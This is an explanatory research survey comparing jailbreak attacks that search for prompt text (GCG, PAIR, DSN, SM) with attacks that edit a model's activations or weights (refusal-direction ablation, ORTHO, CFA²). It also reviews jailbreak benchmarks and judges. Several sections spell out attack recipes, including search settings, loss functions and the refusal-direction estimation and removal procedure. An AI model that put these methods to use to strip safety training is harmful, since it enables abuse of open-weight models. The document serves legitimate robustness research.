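# Internal-intervention baselines in jailbreak research: comparing attacks on a model's activations with attacks on its prompt

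## Attacking refusals through the prompt or from inside the model

A jailbreak is a method for making a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In most jailbreaks, a person or a program rewrites the request or adds text to it until the model answers. An internal intervention keeps the request as written and changes the numbers the model computes while answering, or edits the model's weights to the same effect. Papers on jailbreaks increasingly include an internal intervention as a baseline, a known method tested alongside a new one so that readers can judge the new one's results.

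### How a chat model answers, and how it refuses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave researchers the usual picture of what happens there. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as

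$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}),$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$. The attention part (Attn) brings in information from the tokens up to that point, and the MLP, a small neural network, works on one position at a time. Researchers call these intermediate values activations. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, emits one token, and goes round again with that token added to the text. Because each layer adds to the same vector, a change made halfway up the stack reaches every layer above it.

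A chat model is a language model with extra training in following instructions. The software around it wraps the user's message in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The software often also puts the operator's instructions, called the system prompt, before the message. An ordinary user controls only the message, but someone who runs the model on their own machine controls the whole input and, as Arditi and colleagues point out, can leave out the system prompt.

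Safety training is a further round of fine-tuning, commonly on human preferences between answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The model may well still have the knowledge needed to answer. *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Zhou, Song et al., 2026) assumes that it does, and a jailbreak would have little to recover otherwise.

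Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, which worked poorly when the user's intent was unclear. With GPT-5, the company introduced training that rewards helpful answers within safety limits, such as general answers that leave out dangerous detail. The benchmarks described below all predate that change, and most sort every answer into success or failure.

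### Searching for text that works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known automatic attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG appends a suffix to the request, typically 20 tokens that end up looking like gibberish. It searches for the tokens that make the model most likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. The attacker doesn't have to specify the rest of the answer, because a model that has started by agreeing tends to continue. The target includes the restatement because a suffix amounting to "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make "Sure" more likely, but wouldn't get the model to answer the original request.

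For a request $q$, a suffix $s$ and a target opening $y^\star$ of $M$ tokens, GCG minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p\left(y^\star_m \mid q, s, y^\star_{1:m-1}\right).$$

Suppose the opening has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in turn. The whole opening has probability 0.02, and the loss is about 3.9. If a change to the suffix makes the three probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the opening's probability rises to 0.2 and the loss falls to about 1.6.

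Finding such a change is the hard part, since tokens are discrete and nobody can nudge a word by a hundredth. One round of the search goes like this, with the settings that Zou and colleagues used:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 suffix positions, and list for each position the 256 replacement tokens that the gradient marks as most promising.
2. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from those 5,120 possibilities.
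3. Run the model on all 512 altered suffixes and measure the true loss of each.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss.

The search repeats this for 500 rounds. The third step is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while a token swap is a discrete jump, so the gradient's ranking is only approximate. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) attributes GCG's failures on heavily defended models to noise in this ranking. The third step also takes most of the time, because 512 trials in each of 500 rounds add up to 256,000 evaluations for one suffix. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per test case on a model with 7 billion parameters, using one A100 graphics processor.

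*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaces GCG's gradient-guided search with a genetic algorithm. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak prompt, has a language model paraphrase it into varied versions, scores each version with the same kind of loss as GCG, and combines the better ones by swapping sentences and words between them. The resulting prompts are readable, so they get past filters that catch GCG's suffixes by flagging improbable text.

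*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR, which uses a second language model to write the attack prompts. The target model answers each prompt, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker model uses the exchange to write another prompt. When PAIR succeeds, it often needs fewer than 20 queries, but it jailbroke Llama 2 on only 4% of requests and Claude 2 on none.

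These attacks need different kinds of access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, which only allows querying a system and observing its outputs, from white-box access to its weights, activations and gradients. PAIR needs only black-box access. GCG needs white-box access for its search, but it produces text that anyone can paste into a closed system. Zou and colleagues did this with suffixes found on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco. By trying several suffixes per request, they got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 on 86.6% of requests and from Claude 2 on 2.1%.

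The PAIR paper reserves "prompt-level" for attacks in readable language and calls GCG "token-level". *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) divides the field in the same way. The distinction hardly matters for a comparison with internal interventions, because GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all search for text. All three are prompt-level optimisation attacks in the wider sense of the term. They are still in use, and Najmuldeen and Mousavi chose GCG in October 2026 as the most representative attack of its type.

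### Changing the hidden state instead

HarmBench's definition of the attack success rate (ASR) shows neatly where the two approaches part:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a test prompt, $f$ is the model, $y$ is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR search for a more effective prompt $x$ without changing $f$, whereas an internal intervention alters $f$ and keeps the same prompt.

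Arditi and colleagues give a harmless demonstration. They asked Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, and it produced an ordinary list. Then they put the same question while adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer, at every token position:

$$x' = x + r.$$

Adding the vector $r$ to Gemma's activations made it refuse a question about yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous without proper guidance, even though the question itself was unchanged. This vector is called the refusal direction, and it is the direction along which the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests differ on average. The attack removes this direction from the activations, which makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse.

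Many people are able to intervene on a model's activations. *Activation Surgery* (Jenny, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) lists the realistic settings: a model running on a workstation, a self-hosted server, a customised inference program, or a research pipeline whose engineers already log hidden states for other purposes. In these settings, an attacker can read an intermediate value and overwrite it before the next layer runs, without any training data. A customer of a closed chatbot can't do this; only the developer, or an auditor with unusual access, can try an internal intervention on such a system.

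Some attacks combine elements of both approaches. Directional-GCG, from *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), searches for a suffix as GCG does, but computes its loss from the model's hidden state.

### One attack per request, or one for all

GCG as described above is prompt-specific because it runs a new search for every request. A universal attack is fitted once and then applied unchanged to requests that weren't used to fit it. Zou and colleagues made a universal version of GCG by summing the losses and gradients over several requests and searching for one suffix that works on all of them. They added each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They fitted a single suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others.

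A tailored attack does not always succeed more often than a shared suffix, even though it gets a new search for each request. In the HarmBench figures that Arditi and colleagues reproduce for Llama 2 7B, prompt-specific GCG has a success rate of 34.5%, against 20.0% for the shared-suffix version. In the original GCG experiments on the same model, individual suffixes had a success rate of 56%, against 84% for one suffix used on unseen requests. It is therefore not safe to assume that tailoring gives an advantage when reading a table that mixes the two.

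A successful attack does not always demonstrate the model's own abilities. With enough search on a single prompt, an attacker can force a model to print almost anything. GCG made Vicuna 7B reproduce an exact target string in 88% of cases, but the attacker supplied the content and the model contributed little. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used only universal attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* to rule out this kind of answer-forcing and credit successes to the model's abilities.

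Internal interventions can be universal or prompt-specific. Removing one refusal direction for all requests is universal, and its natural counterpart among prompt attacks is universal GCG. Jenny and colleagues' attack is prompt-specific because they write a harmless twin for each harmful request and copy activations from it.

### The four benchmarks

A benchmark supplies the requests and a way to judge the answers. Zou and colleagues published AdvBench together with GCG in 2023, and three others followed in early 2024. Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench to cover more kinds of harm under standard settings. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) prioritizes reproducibility and archives the attack prompts. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) responds to papers that claimed near-perfect success for attacks whose answers turned out to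 be vacuous.

| Benchmark | Requests | Judge | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500 harmful strings; about 500 harmful behaviours | Exact match for strings; people or a keyword rule for behaviours | Printing the string, or a reasonable attempt at the behaviour |
| HarmBench | 510 behaviours | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B; a hash check for copyright | Showing the behaviour or clearly trying to |
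| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful behaviours, 100 matching benign ones | Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt | A verdict of "jailbroken" |
| StrongREJECT | 313 forbidden prompts in six categories | A language model with a rubric, or a fine-tuned Gemma 2B | Useful content, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Sources differ on how many behaviours AdvBench contains. Its creators give 500, while Souly and colleagues count 520 and note that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. Originally, an attack succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, with human judgement where necessary. Many later papers use a simpler rule, under which an answer succeeds if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal" and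 "Hello!". This rule therefore counts a fully compliant answer as a failure if it contains the word "illegal", and it counts nonsense as a success if none of the listed phrases appear.

The keyword rule often misjudges answers. When Chao and colleagues compared judges for JailbreakBench on 300 examples labelled by experts, the rule agreed with the experts on 56% of them and Llama 3 70B agreed on 90.7%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% when judged by keywords and 2.7% when judged by a model following StrongREJECT's instructions. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers they checked, the model had only translated the request back into English.

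HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, of which 200 are standard requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context, and 110 come with an image. A text-only model can attempt at most 400 of them. The benchmark reserves 100 behaviours for tuning and 410 for testing, and papers that report HarmBench results often use only part of the test set. Arditi and colleagues, for example, used its 159 standard behaviours, which are less than a third of the full benchmark.

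HarmBench and StrongREJECT also disagree, quite deliberately, about what a jailbreak is. HarmBench gives full credit to a harmful program that doesn't run, since the aim is to measure the safeguard separately from the model's skill. StrongREJECT asks what the attacker gained. Its judge decides whether the model refused ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), rates how specific and how convincing the answer is ($s$ and $c$, each from 1 to 5), and combines the three. In the rescaled form that Nguyen and colleagues write out,

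$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

An answer rated 3 and 4 scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a cheerful non-refusal with nothing in it.

JailbreakBench takes 45 of its 100 harmful behaviours from earlier collections, 18 of them from AdvBench. It also includes a benign set that matches the harmful one topic by topic, to expose defences that refuse everything. The benchmark formally defines jailbreaking as a search for a prompt, and its rules don't let attackers alter the system prompt or write the start of the model's answer. Researchers testing an internal intervention can use its requests and judge, but they have no attack prompt to archive.

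The choice of benchmark can affect measured success rates more than the choice of attack. Prompt-specific GCG against Llama 2 7B scores 56% on AdvBench, 34.5% on HarmBench and 3% on JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their 3% result mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge.

### Why run an internal baseline

One reason to attack a model from the inside is to find out what an attacker with the weights can do. Testing prompts alone can't show this. Che and colleagues observe that there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. They compare testing with internal attacks to structural engineering, where a building has to withstand loads several times heavier than its intended use. Internal attacks are also a realistic threat to a model with public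 weights, since anyone can download the file and change it. Yet Che and colleagues say that Meta's reported safety testing before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no attacks on weights or activations.

The other reason concerns new attack methods. Zhou and colleagues propose CFA², which uses a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into more interpretable features) to find what they describe as a defence-related direction, then edits the weights to suppress it. They compare it with prompt attacks and with ORTHO, the weight edit from Arditi and colleagues that stops a model from writing the refusal direction into its residual stream. The comparison with ORTHO is more informative because both methods end with the same type of weight edit, so a gap between them reflects how each finds its direction. If CFA² beat a prompt attack such as GCG, the advantage might come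 mostly from being able to edit the weights, so the result wouldn't show whether the new way of finding the direction had helped.

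## Deciding which attacks count as internal interventions

Zhou and colleagues add three baselines, ORTHO, SM and DSN, to their CFA² comparison because these attacks are closer in kind to their own method. They describe all three as baselines for "white-box or internal-intervention settings", but only ORTHO changes the model. SM and DSN each produce a string of text that the attacker pastes after the request. Other papers classify attacks differently, so a baseline's label is a poor guide to what it does. We can settle most cases by asking what the attacker has changed by the time the model generates its answer.

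### What the attacker has changed at generation time

A model goes through the same steps for every token it produces:

$$\text{text} \to \text{tokens} \to \text{input vectors} \to \text{activations} \to \text{probabilities} \to \text{next token}.$$

The weights determine how the model turns tokens into probabilities. A decoding rule, such as "always take the most likely token", then uses those probabilities to choose the next token. An attacker can interfere with the text, the input vectors, the activations, the weights or the decoding rule.

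An attacker can change the prompt's text with only an ordinary user's access, even if finding the right text required more. The model normally converts each token into a fixed vector, usually called an embedding, by looking it up in a table. An attacker who changes these vectors directly has to run the model on their own machine, because public interfaces generally accept only text.

An attacker who changes the activations must overwrite them while the model runs. Directional ablation, for example, removes the refusal direction at every layer. An attacker who edits the weights needs write access to the model file only once, and the edited model then runs on ordinary software. Arditi and colleagues show that one such edit, ORTHO, is mathematically equivalent to directional ablation. It would be odd to call only one of them internal, so the term "internal intervention" covers both.

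Decoding attacks change how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities, for instance by raising the randomness or blocking certain words. They act after the last layer has finished, so they aren't internal interventions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, classes them as gray-box because the attacker needs control of the decoding settings but not the weights. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on language models, groups them with activation steering and the ablation of refusal directions because all of them happen during inference. It acknowledges that this category is an awkward fit, since some of the attacks in it need white-box access and others don't.

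In a loose sense, every attack changes the activations. A new prompt produces new hidden states, and so does a new decoding rule, because the tokens it picks go back into the model. An attack counts as internal if the model under attack computes different hidden states from the untouched model when both are given exactly the same tokens, meaning the prompt plus the answer so far. Directional ablation and ORTHO are internal by this test, but GCG, PAIR and decoding attacks are not.

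### SM and DSN both end in text

SM stands for Stance Manipulation. In *Jailbreak LLMs through Internal Stance Manipulation*, Fu, Su and colleagues (2025) start with an internal intervention, but only for analysis. For 400 pairs of prompts, they took a hidden state that the model had computed for a harmful prompt and wrote it into the model's run on a benign prompt, at the same layer and token position. They then measured how much this raised the model's likelihood of beginning with "I", as in "I cannot", relative to "Sure". In the middle layers, hidden states at the template tokens after the request had a strong effect. Fu and colleagues say these states carry a "refusal stance".

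Their attack doesn't write anything into the hidden states. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of benign ones. Record the hidden state $H$ at the last template token in one layer, and average it over each set to get $c_h$ and $c_b$.
2. Compute the direction from the harmful average to the benign one, scaled to length 1: $e = (c_b - c_h)/\lVert c_b - c_h \rVert$.
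3. Append a 20-token suffix $s$ to the request $x$, and score it with the loss below.
4. Improve the suffix by GCG-style token swaps until a judge counts the answer as harmful or the search reaches its limit.

$$\mathcal{L}(x \oplus s) = -\big[H(x \oplus s) - H(x)\big]^{\top} e \;-\; \alpha \log P(\hat{y} \mid x \oplus s)$$

Here $x \oplus s$ is the request followed by the suffix, $\hat{y}$ is an affirmative opening like GCG's, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The left-hand term rewards a suffix for moving the hidden state towards the benign average. The right-hand term is essentially GCG's loss. Fu and colleagues included it because the direction also captures irrelevant differences between the two sets of prompts, and following the direction alone often led to answers unrelated to the request.

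Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with $e = (0.6, 0.8)$. The request alone gives $(1, 1)$ and the request with a suffix gives $(2, 3)$. The change is $(1, 2)$, its component along $e$ is $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$, and the left-hand term contributes $-2.2$ to the loss. The model computed $(2, 3)$ from the text, and an unedited copy would do the same. SM is therefore an internally guided prompt attack, because it reads hidden states but produces a suffix. Fu and colleagues also tried their suffixes on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which they could not have done with an edit to a model's activations.

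DSN is further still from an internal intervention. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, keep GCG's search and change its loss to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DSN}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{affirmative}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}.$$

The affirmative term is GCG's target loss with extra weight on the earliest tokens. The extra weight is needed because GCG's loss can be low on average while the first token remains unlikely, in which case the model may open with "Sorry" and carry on refusing. The refusal term penalises the model for giving probability to phrases on a list of typical refusals. For a token with probability $q$, the penalty is $-\log(1-q)$, which is about 2.3 when $q = 0.9$ and about 0.1 when $q = 0.1$. This penalty never falls below zero, whereas the more obvious choice, reversing the sign of the usual loss, would give $\log q$, which falls without limit as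 $q$ approaches zero and would dominate the affirmative term.

Both of DSN's terms depend on the probabilities of output tokens, not on hidden states. DSN is therefore an ordinary prompt-level optimisation attack with a better objective. The DSN paper also classifies it as an optimisation attack, in a table that lists methods that modify the model's architecture separately. The paper presents it as an advantage that anyone can append a finished suffix to a request and send it through an API.

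### The baselines in the CFA² paper

Zhou and colleagues describe SM and DSN inconsistently. In their review of earlier work, they say SM modifies internal states. In their appendix, they say it optimises prompts, using internal representations as guidance, and they describe DSN as a form of suffix optimisation. Their table of attack-time procedures also lists DSN under suffix optimisation, but it lists SM under "internal-state search". The appendix description is the one that matches the original papers.

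The baselines are described as grouped by access, but the actual groups don't follow that rule. GCG is listed with the prompt-level and query-based attacks, and DSN with the white-box ones. Both use the same gradients in the same search, so if DSN is a white-box baseline, GCG is too.

The grouping affects what a reader takes from the results. Averaged over four models, the reported success rates are 91.8% for SM, 75.3% for DSN, 47.7% for GCG and 38.2% for ORTHO. Someone who counts SM, DSN and ORTHO as internal interventions will conclude that such baselines mostly beat prompt attacks. Move SM and DSN to where they belong and the conclusion flips: the only internal baseline does worse than GCG, and the two strongest baselines are searches for text. (Whether those numbers are fair to ORTHO is a separate matter.)

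The main version of CFA² is an internal intervention because it makes a fixed edit to the model's weights. The version that Zhou and colleagues used in their transfer experiment is an internally guided prompt attack. They wrote 20 natural-language variants of each request and used the hidden states of Llama 2 7B to look for one that kept the features tied to the task and showed little activity in those tied to refusal. They then sent the chosen variant as plain text to larger Llama 2 models, without using those models' internals.

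### Grouping by access or by what changes

There is still a decent case for the broader grouping. Anyone who can compute SM's direction has the weights on a machine they control and could have edited them instead. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to assume that one attacker can use all of these methods, and may not care which of them produce a text prompt. SM and ORTHO also start from much the same observation, a difference between average hidden states, so it is natural to compare them.

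Classifying attacks by the access they require is unhelpful because it counts GCG, the standard example of a prompt attack, as an internal intervention. It also does not settle how to classify decoding attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) groups them with fine-tuning as "model-level" jailbreaks that need white-box access, whereas *SoK* describes them as needing no access to the weights.

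Grouping attacks by what they change makes results easier to interpret. If a suffix works, some input makes the unmodified model comply. ORTHO's success shows that an edited copy complies, but not whether any prompt would have had the same effect on the original. The suffix also appears in the prompt, where a filter might catch it. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) separates prompt-level from model-level attacks in roughly this way. Its model-level group includes LatentFusion, which edits hidden states, and NeuroStrike, which overwrites weights.

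The two groupings can be used together. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreaks, classifies attacks both by the attacker's permissions and by the level at which the attack intervenes (prompt, inference or model). Reporting both for each baseline avoids the confusion in the CFA² comparison, because "white-box" can then describe the attacker's access while "internal intervention" keeps its narrower meaning.

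### Input vectors that match no text

Embedding attacks are the one family that the test doesn't settle. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, leave the weights alone and place a few extra vectors after the embedded request, where a GCG suffix would go. They then adjust those vectors by gradient descent to make an affirmative opening more likely:

$$e_{\text{adv}}^{t+1} = e_{\text{adv}}^{t} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}\big).$$

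At each step $t$, the attack changes every number in the adversarial vectors $e_{\text{adv}}$ by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss. Because vectors, unlike tokens, can change gradually, the attack can update all of them at once without trial swaps. However, the finished vectors may not correspond to any words.

A toy vocabulary shows what goes wrong if the attacker tries to turn optimized embedding vectors back into text. Suppose "cat" has the vector $(1, 0)$, "dog" has the vector $(0, 1)$, and the attack settles on $(0.9, 0.3)$. The nearest token is "cat", but typing "cat" gives the model $(1, 0)$, which lacks the offset that made the attack succeed.

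*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) presents an extreme case. Its attack, PEO, adjusts the vectors of the request's own tokens instead of adding new ones, with a penalty that keeps them close to their starting values. On every model tested, converting the result to the nearest tokens gave back the original request word for word, so an attacker who sent that text to a closed chatbot would just be asking the original question.

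Papers differ on whether attacks that optimise input vectors, also called soft prompts, count as internal interventions. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* lists them among prompt-level attacks. *Depth Charge* (2026) groups them with changes to hidden states and calls the whole class "embedding-level". Che and colleagues count them as attacks on the model's internals.

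An embedding attack can reasonably be counted as either a prompt attack or an internal intervention. It enters where the prompt enters, and every layer then runs unmodified. But the residual stream starts out as the embedding, so changing the input vector overwrites the residual stream at its first point. In the experiments of Che and colleagues, the embedding attack and the latent attack both add a trained perturbation of limited size to the vectors of a fixed opening text. The main difference is that the embedding attack adds it before the first layer and the latent attack adds it at layer 5. Comparing the attacked model with an untouched model given the same tokens doesn't settle the question either, because vectors that match no text have no corresponding tokens to give the untouched model.

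It seems best to list embedding attacks separately. An attacker can't send embeddings to a closed model, so in a comparison of what attackers could send to one, these attacks belong with the internal interventions. They are closer to prompts if the question is whether unedited weights can produce a harmful answer. A method that optimises vectors and then finds tokens that still work is a prompt attack, because it ends in text.

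### Model tampering, and why fine-tuning stands apart

Che and colleagues use a wider term, "model tampering attacks", for any attack that modifies a model's activations or weights. They test six: perturbations of the embeddings, perturbations of a hidden layer, pruning (which deletes the weights that matter least), and three kinds of fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for running such attacks, divides them into attacks on weights and attacks on representations. Every internal intervention is a tampering attack, but some tampering attacks, mainly fine-tuning, are not internal interventions.

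Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples that the attacker chooses. It counts as internal on a literal reading of the test, because the untouched model would compute different hidden states from the same tokens. Papers nevertheless tend to treat it as a separate baseline, as Schwinn and colleagues do. One reason is that if the training examples contain harmful answers, the model's later harmful answers may come partly from them. ORTHO needs harmful requests to find its direction, but Arditi and colleagues point out that it needs no harmful answers and no gradient-based training. An attacker can also write down exactly what ORTHO removes, whereas fine-tuning may change any of the weights it trains in ways that nobody specified beforehand.

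Fine-tuning and activation attacks also require different access. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, so customers can change weights they never see, but no such service lets them delete a direction from the residual stream. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5.

Some experimental evidence also supports keeping fine-tuning separate. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had gone through training to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and looked for patterns in which attacks recovered it from which versions. The largest pattern separated the two adversarial kinds of fine-tuning from all the other attacks, including those on embeddings and hidden layers. Fine-tuning on harmless text behaved more like the prompt attacks that use no gradients, so the training data may matter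 more than changing the weights. This evidence is about recovering removed knowledge, and for jailbreaks they had only nine models, too few to show much about how the attacks relate.

The table below applies these criteria to eleven methods. A "yes" in the last column means that an attacker can send the method's output to a closed model, though the attack may still fail there. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tried DSN and GCG suffixes on models from the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini families without success.

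| Method | What the attacker reads | What differs at generation | Can it go to a closed model? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | The model's answers | Prompt text | Yes | Prompt-level |
| GCG | Output probabilities, gradients | Prompt text | Yes | Prompt-level |
| DSN | Output probabilities, gradients | Prompt text | Yes | Prompt-level |
| SM | Hidden states, output probabilities, gradients | Prompt text | Yes | Internally guided prompt attack |
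| CFA² prompt selection | Hidden states of a smaller related model | Prompt text | Yes | Internally guided prompt attack |
| Embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues | Output probabilities, gradients | Extra input vectors | No | Boundary |
| PEO | Output probabilities, gradients | Input vectors of the request itself | No | Boundary |
| Directional ablation | Hidden states | Activations | No | Internal intervention |
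| ORTHO | Hidden states | Weights, by a fixed edit | No | Internal intervention |
| CFA² weight edit | Hidden states | Weights, by a fixed edit | No | Internal intervention |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Gradients on training examples | Weights, by training | Only through a fine-tuning service | Other model tampering |

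## How the standard baseline removes the refusal direction

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) describes removing the refusal direction as the canonical white-box attack on models with public weights. To build ORTHO, Arditi and colleagues estimate many candidate directions, test them to pick one, and remove it from the model. Researchers can make a mistake at any of these stages and still report the result as ORTHO.

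### Estimating the candidates

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for training, and another 32 of each kind for validation. The harmful training prompts came from AdvBench and two smaller collections, and the harmful validation prompts came from HarmBench. The harmless ones all came from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". The researchers made sure none of these prompts appeared in the tests.

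They ran the model on every training prompt and recorded the residual stream at each layer, at each of the template tokens that follow the request. By then the model has processed the whole request and is about to start its answer. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, they averaged the activations over each set of prompts and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

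The vector $r$ is the difference between two means, and its length is the distance between them. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat{r}$ in the same direction. Each combination of layer and token position gives one candidate vector, so a model with 16 layers and 7 template tokens has 112 candidates.

Any two prompts differ in topic and wording as well as in harmfulness. Averaging over 128 varied prompts cancels most of these differences, but any that systematically separates the two sets will remain, whether or not it has to do with harm. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took their prompts from much the same sources, and 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, against 19% of the harmless ones. When they computed a difference in means at the last token of the request itself, the result mostly reflected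 which token that was in 71 of the 75 pretraining runs they examined. Measuring at the template tokens is safer, but at the last template token in a late layer, the request's final token still explained between 19% and 57% of the variation along the refusal direction.

### Choosing one candidate

It would be slow to generate full answers for every candidate, so Arditi and colleagues looked only at the first token of the reply. Each family of models tends to open its refusals in one or two ways, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". They added up the probabilities of the tokens that begin those phrases and took the log-odds:

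$$\text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

The metric is about 2.2 if the model gives those tokens a combined probability of 0.9, zero if it gives them 0.5, and about −2.2 if it gives them 0.1. They then computed three scores for each candidate on the validation prompts.

| Score | What happens to the model | What the score measures | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
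| Bypass | Direction removed, harmful prompts | Average refusal metric | As low as possible |
| Induce | Vector added, harmless prompts | Average refusal metric | Above 0 |
| KL | Direction removed, harmless prompts | Change in the next-token probabilities | Below 0.1 |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. Arditi and colleagues also required a candidate to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction close to the output may correspond to one particular token, and removing it might only stop the model from producing the "I" in "I cannot". Among the candidates that met all the requirements, they chose the one with the lowest bypass score.

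The chosen directions came from layers between about a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the stack. Some only just met the selection criteria. Llama 3 70B had an induce score of 0.126, compared with more than 6 for the two Gemma models. Two of the 13 models had KL scores above 0.09.

Researchers still use this recipe, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) keeps the same numbers of training and validation prompts. Others, such as Shi and colleagues, have changed it by doubling the training prompts to 256 of each kind, considering only a few layers, and combining the bypass rate with a KL penalty in a single score. Either version might appear in a table under the same name.

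### Removing the direction, and adding it

Directional ablation replaces every activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x.$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is a single number, the component of $x$ along $\hat{r}$. The formula subtracts $\hat{r}$ times that number from $x$, which makes the component exactly zero and leaves everything at right angles to $\hat{r}$ unchanged.

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, with $x = (3, 4, 2)$ and $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The component of $x$ along $\hat{r}$ is $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$. Subtracting $5\hat{r} = (3, 4, 0)$ from $x$ leaves $(0, 0, 2)$.

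The attack removes the refusal direction at every token position and twice in each layer, before attention and again before the MLP. If it removed the direction only once, later layers could write it back.

Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, but with the intervention, refusals dropped sharply and unsafe answers became common. For Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. More answers were judged safe than contained a refusal phrase because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when the researchers asked an edited model for irrefutable evidence that the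 Earth is flat, it said it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round.

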